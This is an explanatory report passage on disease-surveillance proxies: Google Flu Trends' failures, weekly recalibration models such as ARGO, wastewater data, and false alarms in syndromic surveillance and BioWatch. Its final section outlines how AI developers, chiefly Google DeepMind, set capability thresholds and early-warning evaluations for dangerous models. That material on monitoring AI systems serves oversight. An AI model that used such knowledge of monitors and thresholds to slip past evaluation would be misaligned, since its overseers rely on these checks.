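People can also distort a measure on purpose. Companies and political campaigns, for example, have tried to make their products or candidates trend on Twitter because they know journalists watch it. Lazer's team described this as a general danger for measures based on online behaviour but saw no sign of it in Google Flu Trends. Manipulating the estimates would have been difficult because Google kept the queries secret, and someone would have had to inflate enough of them for two years.

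Google had reason to fear interference, even from people who meant no harm. When the service launched in 2008, *The New York Times* printed an example query that was in the model, and Google immediately saw more searches for it. The extra searches probably came from curious readers, but the model could not have distinguished them from searches by people with flu. Copeland and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the list of queries confidential.

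Because Google kept the search terms secret, outsiders could not properly check any of the explanations. Olson and colleagues write that without the terms it was difficult to tell why the system performed badly or to recommend improvements. The published estimates were also confusing. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for past years actually contained the 2008 model's, which they could confirm only by finding an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. For 6 October 2013, two sets of figures supposedly from the same model gave 1.4% and 0.3%. Google also did not release its data on news coverage, although those data raised no privacy concerns.

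Google itself could probably have come much closer to an answer. If its logs recorded whether a person had typed a query or clicked on a suggestion, engineers could have counted the clicks among the model's queries before and after February 2012. A large rise in clicks would have suggested that the search page caused the drift. A rise mainly in typed queries, concentrated in weeks of heavy news coverage, would have suggested that the coverage caused it.

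Publishing only the retired 2008 list would still have been unsafe while the service was running, because the few queries the two models shared supplied half of the newer model's search volume. That objection no longer applied after Google closed the site in 2015, but the original 45 terms were never released, according to *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (Cai and Sousa-Pinto, 2022).

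### Searching since COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers see again how quickly search habits can change. Cai and Sousa-Pinto used Google Trends, a public tool that reports the relative popularity of searches, to build a forecast from four years of US flu searches, starting in January 2016. They compared it with actual searches in the year that began on 21 January 2020, the day CDC confirmed the first US case of COVID-19.

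National flu searches were above the forecast's 95% range in six of the first 13 weeks. Combined searches for cough, fever, sore throat and difficulty breathing were outside their expected range in the same six weeks. National flu searches then returned to the expected range for the rest of the year. In New York State, which had a severe early outbreak, flu searches were outside the expected range in 21 of the 52 weeks.

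The correlation between flu searches and the CDC's ILI percentage fell from 0.90 in the year before the pandemic to 0.64 in its first year. The correlation between flu searches and the share of news stories mentioning flu hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.75. Cai and Sousa-Pinto suggest that media coverage may explain the unusual searches, which would be consistent with Google's account of 2012–13.

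The weaker match with CDC's figures has another possible cause. Patients with COVID-19 could count towards the ILI percentage, but people who knew they had it would have had less reason to search for flu. The two series could therefore have diverged even if people with flu searched as before.

Artificial intelligence may now be reducing health searches, the opposite of the effect that the list of conditions had in 2012. Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written answers above many US search results, which can make a second search unnecessary. Some people also take their symptoms to a chatbot instead of a search engine, and those conversations don't add to Google's query counts. It is not yet clear how much either change has affected flu searches.

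In the earlier example, suppose a quarter of the ill people who used to search now ask a chatbot instead. The search rate among the ill falls from 20% to 15%, and the old model estimates that 1.5% of people are ill when the true figure is 2%. Google Flu Trends used flu queries as a share of all searches, so its estimate would have fallen in this way only if people moved health questions to chatbots faster than other questions.

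The wording of searches could also matter. Someone used to chatbots might type a whole sentence into Google, saying how high their fever is and when it started. The original model, which counted only exact phrases, would miss that search even if the person had flu.

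## Can regular correction against real case data keep a proxy accurate?

Regular correction could have removed most of the error in Google Flu Trends, because the CDC kept publishing the figures that Google was trying to estimate, though a week or two late. Flu usually rises and falls gradually, so those late figures are a fairly good guide to current levels, and a proxy is useful only if it is more accurate than an estimate based on them alone.

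### A rival made from old figures

Lazer and colleagues built a model from weeks-old CDC figures and flu's usual seasonal pattern, without search data. They compared it with Google's estimates, and with a model that combined the two, on weeks they had kept out of the fitting. The average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, were 0.486 for Google, 0.311 for the CDC-based model and 0.232 for the combination.

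The combined model also adjusted for Google's recent errors, which tended to persist. If Google's estimate had lately been two points too high, it was probably still too high.

The combination's error was less than half of Google's but only a quarter lower than that of CDC's old figures. The second comparison shows what the searches contributed, because health officials already have CDC's figures. A search-based estimate helps them only if it is more accurate than those figures alone.

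High correlations are especially unconvincing without such a benchmark. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) reports that simply repeating the previous week's CDC figure every week from March 2009 to July 2015 would have given a correlation of 0.96 with the true percentages, compared with 0.88 for Google's estimates.

The table shows how well a crude correction would have worked in the winter of 2012–13, using figures that Copeland and colleagues published. The correction divides Google's new estimate by the ratio of Google's estimate to CDC's figure for the previous week. The table compares this method with repeating CDC's previous figure.

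| Week beginning | CDC | Google | Google, corrected | CDC's previous week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.62% | 6.07% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 5.45% | 4.65% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 4.52% | 4.33% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 4.03% | 4.52% |
| Average error (points) | | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The correction removes about 84% of Google's error. It works almost perfectly in mid-January, when Google's estimates were consistently about 2.3 times too high, and badly in the first two weeks, when the ratio was still growing. Repeating CDC's previous figure does better still. (These are CDC's revised figures, so anyone doing the same sums in January 2013 would have had rougher data.)

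### How ARGO corrects itself

*Recalibration* means refitting a proxy regularly to newly arrived ground truth. Yang, Santillana and Kou's model, ARGO (short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data"), does this every week. It puts recent official figures and individual search terms into one equation:

y(t) = μ + α₁y(t−1) + … + α₅₂y(t−52) + β₁X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀(t) + ε

- y(t) is the logit of the ILI percentage in week t, the same transformation that Google used.
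- y(t−1) to y(t−52) are the official figures for the previous 52 weeks. The most recent ones show the current level of flu, and the older ones show what happened at the same time last year.
- X₁(t) to X₁₀₀(t) are the logarithms of this week's volumes for 100 search terms.
- μ is a constant, the α and β values are weights, and ε is the error.

Each week the model goes through the same steps:

1. CDC publishes a new percentage. It enters a moving window of 104 weeks, and the oldest week drops out.
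2. The model refits every weight to the weeks in the window. There are 153 numbers to set and only 104 weeks to learn from, so many different sets of weights would fit the past perfectly. To choose among them, ARGO minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the squared errors by more than it adds to the penalty.
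3. The model combines the official figures with this week's searches to estimate this week's percentage.

On average, only 14 of the 100 search terms kept a nonzero weight. The terms for 2009 included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", which tracked flu only because both rise in winter, like some of the terms in Google's own top 100. The penalty often eliminated them.

If a change to Google's search page suddenly doubles searches for "flu symptoms", ARGO's next estimate will probably be too high. Once CDC's figure arrives, refitting can reduce the weight on that term or move weight to other terms and to the official figures. Ten weeks after the change, however, 94 of the 104 weeks in the window still reflect the old behaviour. A shorter window would drop the old data sooner, but its weights would be noisier. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested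 another constantly refitted model and found that adding Google Flu Trends to past flu levels reduced the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the window.

Yang and colleagues ran ARGO week by week from 2009 to 2015, giving it only data from before each estimate. The table shows average errors as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's CDC figure, so a value above 1 is worse than using no model.

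| Method | 2009–2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2011–12 | 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 3.28 | 5.03 |
| Last three CDC figures | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Google Flu Trends plus last three CDC figures | 0.89 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Google's rebuilt model did well on the pandemic partly because Google had fitted it to those months. Adding Google's finished estimate to official figures improved accuracy little overall and reduced it in 2011–12. ARGO did better, probably because it could reweight each search term separately, whereas Google's estimate had already merged them into one number. The results hardly changed when Yang and colleagues used the CDC's first releases instead of the revised figures.

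ARGO still made mistakes when conditions changed suddenly. In the week ending 2 May 2009, as swine flu spread, its estimate was too low because past figures pulled it towards the usual spring level. It recovered a week later by giving more weight to searches and less to past figures. In 2012–13 a surge in searches made it miss the peak by a week. Recalibration can only begin once an official figure has revealed the error, so it could not help in the first week of the pandemic, when officials had the least information.

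### Can one data point beat the model?

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's flu estimates with the "recency heuristic", the rule of repeating the latest CDC figure. Across every week for which Google's estimates are available, from March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. With CDC's first releases instead of revised figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

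They argue that in unstable conditions a simple rule can be both more accurate and easier to understand than a complex model. The rule has no weights to fit, so it cannot overfit. It does not respond to news coverage, and if flu jumps to a new level, the rule is wrong once and then catches up.

In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), the Oxford economist Jennifer Castle agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules. She thinks the rule of repeating last week's figure succeeded because it adapts quickly, which a complex model can also do. She also points out that the rule cannot work while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true figure.

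In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) responded by testing a version that adds part of the latest change to the latest figure. If the last two figures were 2% and 4%, it adds 44% of the two-point rise and predicts 4.88%. That would still be far too low if the true figure had doubled again to 8%. But they report that national flu visits seldom double in a week, and that the addition improved accuracy only slightly in the actual flu data.

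The recency heuristic of repeating last week's figure beat Google's published estimates, which had no regular correction for most of those years. It did not beat ARGO, a well-designed model that also used search data but was regularly refitted. Yang and colleagues used the same heuristic as their benchmark and also measured its average error at 0.20 points, compared with about 0.13 for ARGO.

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, by Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University, makes the strongest case for keeping the search data. Their correction fed the three latest official figures and Google's four latest estimates into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Excluding 2012–13, it reduced Google's mean squared error by 44%, lowering the typical error from about 0.62 percentage points to 0.46. A projection from official figures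 alone had a typical error of about 0.55.

In 2012–13 the correction reduced Google's typical error from 2.4 points to 0.8, so it would have prevented the most embarrassing failure. But the projection from official figures alone had an error of only about 0.66 points that season, so including the search data made the estimate less accurate even after correction.

In Kandula and Shaman's season-by-season results, CDC's own first releases had lower error than the corrected estimates in three of the four ordinary seasons. This casts doubt on their claim that the corrected estimates were more accurate. But the corrected estimates were available about a week sooner, which helped with forecasting. Adding them to official data reduced the mean squared error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about a fifth. Adding uncorrected estimates brought no such gain, even with 2012–13 left out.

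Other tests found smaller or less reliable benefits. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, adding Google's estimates to official figures reduced the error in only one of three seasons, and in 2012–13 it raised the average error from 0.30 to 0.45 points. Adding Twitter data reduced the error in all three seasons. In a controlled experiment in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, nowcasts improved every kind of forecast tested, but they helped most with the next few weeks and only marginally with the timing and height of the peak.

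### Choosing searches that follow illness

Recalibration has less to correct if the search terms are well chosen from the start. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) used the 2009 pandemic to choose them. In an ordinary winter, flu and news about flu tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which one people are responding to when they search. The two were easier to separate in 2009, when the alarm came in spring but flu activity was much higher in autumn.

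The team grouped 42 flu-related terms by how their popularity rose and fell during the pandemic. One group of nine, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", followed confirmed cases most closely. Another group, which peaked early in 2009 and then faded, followed news coverage more closely. The team then trained models on later flu seasons and tested them on held-out data. The nine terms gave the best results in four of six test periods, tied with the full list in one and did worse than it in the other. Their R² was between 0.90 and 0.97, while random sets of nine terms averaged between 0.56 and 0.81.

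This is good evidence that some searches have a more lasting link to illness than others, but weaker evidence that choosing them this way makes a nowcast more accurate. A penalty like ARGO's did about as well, although it selected different terms in different seasons. The flu models also used only searches, so the test does not show how much the nine terms would improve a nowcast that already uses last week's official figure.

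The gains were smaller for COVID-19. Accuracy depended heavily on when the training data ended. R² was above 0.6 for some end dates and below zero for others, which is worse than always guessing the average. Searches for "loss of smell" became much less useful after early 2022, as new variants spread and testing habits changed. A search term that stays useful through one pandemic can therefore still become less useful when the disease changes.

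A team that included Lazer tried to measure the connection between illness and searching directly (Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues, 2021, *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*). In the 2014–15 flu season, they asked 654 people about their health, all of whom had already agreed to let a survey company track their web browsing. People in households with fever and cough made 1.57 times as many flu searches as others. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.34), and only 13% of those invited took part.

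The survey also found that fathers made more than eight times as many flu searches when their children had symptoms, while mothers searched often whether or not their children were ill. A rise in searches could therefore mean different things depending on who was searching.

Wojcik and colleagues had human reviewers select relevant queries from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and discard ones such as "Obama sore throat". They then reweighted the searches to match the population of each area. Adding the reweighted searches to a model of past flu figures, already a strong benchmark, modestly reduced its typical error, from 0.261 to 0.234 percentage points one week ahead and from 0.456 to 0.386 two weeks ahead. The larger advantage is that researchers could repeat the survey of symptoms when search habits change, and so check the proxy against reported symptoms as well as doctors' counts.

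### When the official count starts to drift

The amount of virus in sewage is a proxy for COVID-19 infections that does not depend on anyone's decision to search online, see a doctor or take a test, because infected people shed the virus regardless. Researchers at first checked this proxy against reported cases, but then official testing declined. This reversed the usual problem, because the case data became less reliable rather than the proxy.

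*Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance* found that, across US counties, a given concentration of virus in sewage corresponded to progressively fewer reported cases after early 2022. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Rural Kentucky, 2021–2023* found that the correlation between sewage levels and reported cases weakened over time. The Kentucky researchers thought reduced testing was a likely cause, and that by the later part of the study sewage may have reflected infections more completely than reported cases did.

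Elsewhere the two measures still moved together. In Ohio in 2023–24, *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data* found a correlation of 0.88 with reported cases, rising to 0.96 when sewage was compared with cases reported two weeks later. This is compatible with the decline across US counties, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024* found a correlation of only 0.59 with tests by health services, but a stronger one with results that residents reported themselves, which again suggests that part of the mismatch came from the clinical count.

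Wastewater therefore seems to have remained a good guide to when infections rise and fall. It is a less certain guide to how many people are infected, since new variants and growing immunity may change how much virus each infected person sheds.

Recalibrating a proxy against reported cases can make it less accurate when the share of infections that get reported changes. Suppose 10,000 people in a city are infected this month, the same number as in this month last year, and the sewage contains the same amount of virus both times. Last year 40% of infections entered the official count, but this year only 10% do, so reported cases fall from 4,000 to 1,000. A model refitted to reported cases will now convert the same amount of virus into a quarter as many cases. Its estimates will match the official count, but anyone who reads them as infections will think the outbreak is a quarter the size of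 last year's.

Correction therefore works only if new ground truth keeps arriving and its meaning stays the same. Flu surveillance roughly provides such data every week, but nobody yet has it for dangerous AI capabilities. The data can arrive a few weeks late. Schneider and colleagues simulated the Dutch 2017–18 flu season, refitting a search-based model every week but withholding the latest four weeks of official data. The average error was 1.31 cases per 10,000 people for the first missing week and 1.40 for the fourth, so three more weeks of delay made little difference on average. The largest error, 6.36 per 10,000, came in the week when flu peaked at 16.97, and the model had placed the peak three weeks too early.

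If the official figures stop altogether, the correction stops too. ARGO would have to use its own past estimates in place of CDC's figures, so each week's error would carry into the next week's estimate. Its search weights would stay as they were at the last report, much as Google's did after 2009, and nobody could measure how wrong they had become. Mesquita and colleagues ran into this problem with COVID-19 and ended their analysis in May 2023, when the US public health emergency ended, because later changes in how cases were collected and reported made it very difficult to train a model.

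## Why are most alarms for rare events false?

Most alarms for rare events are false because there are far more occasions for a false alarm than for a true one. This is true even if the detector is accurate and has not drifted.

Suppose a detector checks each of 100 cities for an outbreak every day. It gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no outbreak, and it catches 90% of real outbreaks, which occur on average once every ten years across all 100 cities. The detector makes 36,500 checks a year, almost all of them when there is no outbreak, so it gives about 365 false alarms. It gives an average of 0.09 true alarms a year (0.1 outbreaks × 90%), so about one alarm in 4,000 is real.

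### The formula for positive predictive value

The share of alarms that are real is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). It follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an alarm given an event into the chance of an event given an alarm:

P(event | alarm) = P(alarm | event) × P(event) / P(alarm)

An alarm can come from a real event that the detector catches or from a non-event that sets it off. Adding the two gives P(alarm), so:

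PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

- Sensitivity is 0.9 in this example.
- The base rate is how common the event is before any alarm, here one city-day in 365,000.
- 1 − specificity is the false-alarm rate, here 0.01.
- 1 − base rate is the share of city-days with no event, which is almost 1.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate. The table shows the formula's results for a detector with fixed error rates at different event frequencies.

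| How often the event occurs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 check in 3 | 98% |
| 1 check in 100 | 48% |
| 1 check in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 check in 365,000 | 0.025% |

A detector that is excellent for seasonal flu, which is present for much of every year, can therefore be almost useless for a bioterrorist attack. Better sensitivity hardly helps, because catching every outbreak would raise true alarms only from 0.09 to 0.1 a year. For half of all alarms to be real at the current sensitivity, false alarms would have to fall to 0.09 a year, or about one in 400,000 city-days, which would require raising specificity from 99% to 99.99975%.

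*Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar example. If each of the roughly 3,000 US counties ran one detector with a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the country would have about three false alarms a day. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that scans millions of conversations for a few dangerous ones.

### Speed, sensitivity and false alarms

The number of patients with a given symptom varies from day to day, so a detection rule has to separate real increases from noise. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one day's count passes a limit. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up smaller excesses over several days:

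S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + X(t) − k)

X(t) is today's count, and k is a reference value set somewhat above the normal count. S(t) is the running total, which never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when S(t) exceeds a limit, h.

A clinic that normally sees ten patients with fever a day might set k at 12 and h at 8. Counts of 11, 14, 15 and 16 give running totals of 0, 2, 5 and 9, so the alarm sounds on the fourth day. Lowering h to 4 would trigger the alarm a day earlier, but a single unusual day with 17 patients would then set it off too.

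Pervaiz, Pervaiz and colleagues (2012), in *FluBreaks*, measured this trade-off on Google's flu estimates for 2003 to 2011. They ran 24 versions of eight detection rules on three US regions and compared the alarms with outbreaks that two epidemiologists had marked on CDC's data. An alarm counted as early if it came in the two weeks before the outbreak began. These are the averages for each type of rule:

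| Type of rule | Outbreaks caught | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Early alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (compares with the same weeks in past years) | 64.0% | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| Normal (compares with the average and spread of recent weeks) | 96.4% | 11.4% | 36.8% |
| Poisson (assumes the scatter expected of random counts) | 98.8% | 17.5% | 55.1% |
| Negative binomial (allows for more scatter than Poisson) | 99.0% | 28.3% | 75.8% |

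In the table, the types of rule that caught more outbreaks also caught them earlier and gave more false alarms. In 30 weeks without an outbreak, the negative binomial rules would give a false alarm in eight or nine weeks, and the historical rules in one.

Pervaiz and colleagues favour the Poisson and negative binomial rules, partly because their alarms also lasted through more of each epidemic. That is reasonable for flu, which arrives every year, but a false alarm in more than a quarter of quiet weeks would be intolerable for something that happens once a decade. The results probably overstate how well all the rules perform, because Google had fitted its estimates to the CDC's figures for much of the period.

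A rule's settings matter as much as its type. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* used data from one hospital to test 54 versions of the CDC's CUSUM-type rules. On one series of hospital admissions, 12 versions caught every flu outbreak, but they raised false alarms on anywhere from 78 to 817 of the 1,094 days without an epidemic.

Waiting for more data reduces false alarms without lowering sensitivity, but the warning comes later. Issues in Science and Technology describes a simulation that added invented cases to real records of flu symptoms at a city hospital. With nine extra cases over two days, three times the daily average, the alarm sounded only about half the time. When 18 extra cases were spread over nine days, the alarm was no more likely to have sounded by the ninth day. These results are for months outside flu season,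 when detection is easiest. A much larger outbreak would be easier to detect, but doctors would probably notice it without a statistical system.

### Emergency departments in New York and England

*Syndromic surveillance* counts symptoms rather than confirmed diagnoses, in the hope of detecting an outbreak before laboratories can identify it. Many US health departments adopted it after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001. New York City's system, which began that November, sorts each day's emergency department visits by the patient's main complaint and looks for unusual increases citywide or in one area.

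*Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) describes the first year of the city's surveillance system. The health department set the threshold so that each syndrome would give one false signal every 100 days on average, which kept the number of investigations manageable. At that rate, chance should have produced about seven hospital-level signals for fever and respiratory illness in a year (two syndromes × 365 days × 1%). The system produced 25, and investigators did not confirm an outbreak behind any of them. False-alarm rates calculated from a statistical model can therefore be too low, because patients' visits cluster for many reasons that the model leaves out.

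The system did much better with illness that affected the whole city. It signalled the arrival of flu on 25 December 2001, two weeks before laboratories saw an increase in positive tests and three weeks before the network of doctors reported one.

Balter, Weiss and colleagues, in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, reviewed the 236 signals for vomiting and diarrhoea up to August 2004. Of these, 98 were citywide and the rest were local. Three-quarters of the citywide signals came during the annual waves of norovirus and rotavirus, and the city's health department thought that another reflected a real increase in illness after the August 2003 blackout. It could not connect any of the 138 local signals to an outbreak.

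Over the same period the department learned of 49 outbreaks of stomach illness by other means, such as calls from doctors, and the surveillance system detected none of them. In 36 of these outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department, so the system could not have detected them at any threshold. The local signals thus had a very low PPV, and the system had very low sensitivity for local outbreaks, even though more frequent alarms usually increase sensitivity.

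Some of the 138 local signals may have been small outbreaks that nobody recognised. Investigators wrote up only 20 of the 236 signals, and they seldom had laboratory samples, because most patients had gone home by the time a signal appeared.

One of the missed outbreaks shows why greater sensitivity was so hard to achieve. Norovirus made 150 children at a school ill, and 65 of them went to an emergency department that was not in the system. When Balter and colleagues later added that hospital's data and repeated the analysis, they found a signal of six diarrhoea cases in the school's postcode, where 0.2 were expected. But 24 of the 138 local signals had been larger, so staff would probably not have investigated it. Analysing children aged 5 to 17 separately gave a stronger signal, but running such analyses every day, for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, would have added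 296 signals a year to the existing total of about 86.

England's system is much larger. It examines more than 12,000 series of data every day, from family doctors, emergency departments and a telephone advice line. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) uses the records of all 67,505 statistical alarms between August 2013 and October 2015, about 100 a day. Epidemiologists judged that one in a thousand needed public health action and another six in a thousand needed further monitoring.

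### BioWatch and the harmless bacteria

BioWatch is a US government programme that samples the air of more than 30 cities for signs of a biological attack. It began in 2003 and was still operating in November 2026, according to *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (Mauroni, 2026). The fullest public account of its alarms is *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

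About 600 collectors draw air through filters, which staff take to public health laboratories. There, a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test copies any DNA that matches a chosen sequence from a dangerous microbe. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other sequences from the same microbe. It declares an alarm only if those are positive too. The whole process takes 12 to 36 hours.

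From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch declared 149 alarms, and officials linked none to an attack or a threat to public health. Its false-alarm rate was still very low. If 600 collectors had each produced one sample a day for 12 years, they would have produced about 2.6 million samples, or about 18,000 for every alarm. The true rate was probably somewhat higher because the network was smaller at first. There were no attacks to detect in that time, so any alarm would have been false, however accurate the test was.

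The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, disputed the word "false". Its officials argued that the system had detected something real in the air, even if it was harmless, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). They had a point, because an alarm without an attack can arise in three ways:

- The laboratory result is wrong. The sequence is not in the sample, but contamination or a chemical error makes the test positive. Repeating the test would usually reveal the mistake.
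- The test correctly finds the sequence, but in a harmless relative of the dangerous microbe. Repeating the test gives the same answer, and only a test for a different sequence can separate the two.
- The dangerous microbe is present but occurs there naturally. No laboratory test for the species can settle whether someone released it.

Most BioWatch alarms were of the second kind. The tests for *Francisella tularensis*, which causes the potentially fatal disease tularaemia, also reacted to related bacteria that live in the environment and cause no disease. Scientists had never had a reason to measure how common those relatives were, so nobody could have calculated the false-alarm rate in advance. The chemistry was right, but that made no difference to officials deciding whether to close the National Mall in Washington, as some considered doing after an alarm in 2005.

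Any reported PPV depends on what counts as a true alarm. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance* reports that Yemen's system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013 and that staff verified 75% of them as true. Only six led to a confirmed outbreak, so the PPV would be 0.3% if only those counted as true.

BioWatch adopted a stricter standard for a positive result in 2011. Over the following 16 months it also adopted new tests, including one designed to tell dangerous *Francisella* from harmless species. The number of alarms fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011, 5 in 2012, and none in 2013 or 2014. GAO considers this consistent with better specificity but did not test whether the changes caused the drop, and the annual number had ranged from 4 to 31 before them.

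The absence of alarms could also mean that the detector misses attacks. A stricter standard for a positive result generally lowers sensitivity, and GAO found that the department had no reliable information about which attacks BioWatch could detect. Nobody can test this by releasing live anthrax in a city. The stricter standard may also not prevent false alarms for long, since bacteria keep evolving and the current tests can mistake new harmless relatives for dangerous ones.

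### Testing an indicator only on past disasters

Much of the enthusiasm for syndromic surveillance came from one disaster. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. Investigators later found that sales of diarrhoea remedies had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. This is good evidence that sales can give early warning, but it doesn't show how often they triple for some other reason, such as a discount.

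Past disasters can reveal an indicator's sensitivity but not its specificity, which can only be measured on periods without a disaster. If someone tested the 100-city detector on ten past outbreaks, it would catch about nine and could not give any false alarms, so it would look nearly perfect. In use, 3,999 of every 4,000 alarms would be false. Google's original flu model had a milder version of this problem, because its engineers chose search terms using only weeks within flu seasons.

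*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows with simulations that studying only disasters can even create a warning signal where none exists. The fallacy's name comes from criminal trials. In a 1968 California case, an expert put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than one in 12 million. The court treated this as the chance that the defendant, who did match, was innocent. But the two probabilities differ, because several innocent people in a city of millions might match.

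Ecologists look for two signs that a lake, reef or fishery is nearing a sudden collapse. Measurements swing more widely (rising variance), and each one increasingly resembles the one before (rising autocorrelation). Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant throughout, so there was no push towards collapse for a warning signal to detect.

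Some simulated populations collapsed anyway, through bad luck. Boettiger and Hastings examined the period just before collapse in 266 of these populations. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to be rising before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole, because a population can cross the critical size by chance only through a rapid run of losses, and such a run looks like both warning signs.

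When each warning appeared, the population was still more likely to recover than to collapse, so its later collapse does not make the warning a success. A manager who acted on the same pattern in a living population would usually be responding to a false alarm.

One remedy they suggest is to look for the specific pattern that a deteriorating system should produce, instead of any rise in variance. A model built to do this gave no false signal in any of the 266 cases, although they caution that it may not be immune to the bias. Their second, more reliable remedy is to run repeated experiments and count every outcome, including the populations that survive. Scientists have done this with laboratory populations and whole lakes, but nobody can do it with pandemics or terrorist attacks.

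### Second tests, pooled signals and cheap inquiries

A low PPV is less damaging if a second test can check each alarm. Suppose the 100-city detector's alarms go to another test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. False alarms would fall from 365 a year to 3.65, and about one alarm in 46 would be real. With a third such test, false alarms would fall to 0.04 a year, and two in three alarms would be real. But the three tests together would catch only 73% of outbreaks (90% × 90% × 90%).

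The gain from a second test depends on its mistakes being unrelated to those of the first. All 149 BioWatch alarms had already passed a second round of testing. The second-round tests looked for different stretches of DNA, but the harmless relatives evidently shared enough of them to pass both rounds.

Pooling data can also help. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so a hospital that expects 50 patients a day will often be 7 above or below. Ten such hospitals expect 500 between them and vary by about 22. If an outbreak adds five patients at every hospital, no single hospital will notice, but the combined excess of 50 stands out. If it instead adds 20 patients at one hospital, the increase is clear there but lost in the pooled count. Pooling therefore suits widespread illness, which is where New York's system succeeded. Issues in Science and Technology reports that more elaborate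 ways of combining data brought only marginal gains in simulations.

The most persuasive defence of low-PPV alarms is that many cause little trouble. The 100-city detector would give each city fewer than four false alarms a year. That would be a minor nuisance if an analyst could dismiss each in an hour, but not if each closed the airport. England's system works on this principle. An analyst first scores each alarm on points such as its size and whether other data sources show the same increase. Only about 570 of the 67,505 alarms have a recorded second assessment, by a consultant epidemiologist. Lake and colleagues tried to automate the decision, but their best program identified only 51.5% of the alarms that epidemiologists had judged to need action.

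How many alarms are acceptable depends on who has to deal with them. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that gave 85 false alarms and no true ones between January 2008 and May 2009. Health officials found five a month too many, and the team tightened the rule for raising an alarm. Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a real one.

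A small inquiry must also produce an answer in time. In February 2004 New York's system signalled a citywide rise in vomiting and diarrhoea, and the health department sent 20 sample kits to clinics to find the cause. Ten children's samples came back, many inadequate for testing, and four tested positive for norovirus. The department received those results on 24 March, more than five weeks after the signal.

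## What early-warning thresholds do AI developers use?

AI developers mostly describe their thresholds in words, as things a model could do or help someone do, and judge from tests and other evidence whether a model has reached one. CDC's flu baseline, in contrast, is a number that anyone with the data can recalculate. The frameworks of Google, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) contain few such numbers, and each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

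### From a threat scenario to a response plan

In April 2026 Google published version 3.1 of its framework, which covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Applied to biological weapons, the procedure works roughly like this:

1. Staff describe a *threat scenario*, a plausible route from the model to serious harm. For example, a small group with little money might use the model to make and release a biological agent.
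2. From the scenario they define a *critical capability level*, the least a model would need to be able to do for severe harm to follow. A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.
3. They also set a lower *tracked capability level*, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google added these levels to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which the company updated in April 2026.
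4. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, staff run *early warning evaluations*. They try to give the model the software tools and extra computing time that real users might add.
5. They compare the evidence with an *alert threshold* below the critical level. The threshold may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information.
6. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff draw up a *response plan*, usually with tighter security and safeguards.

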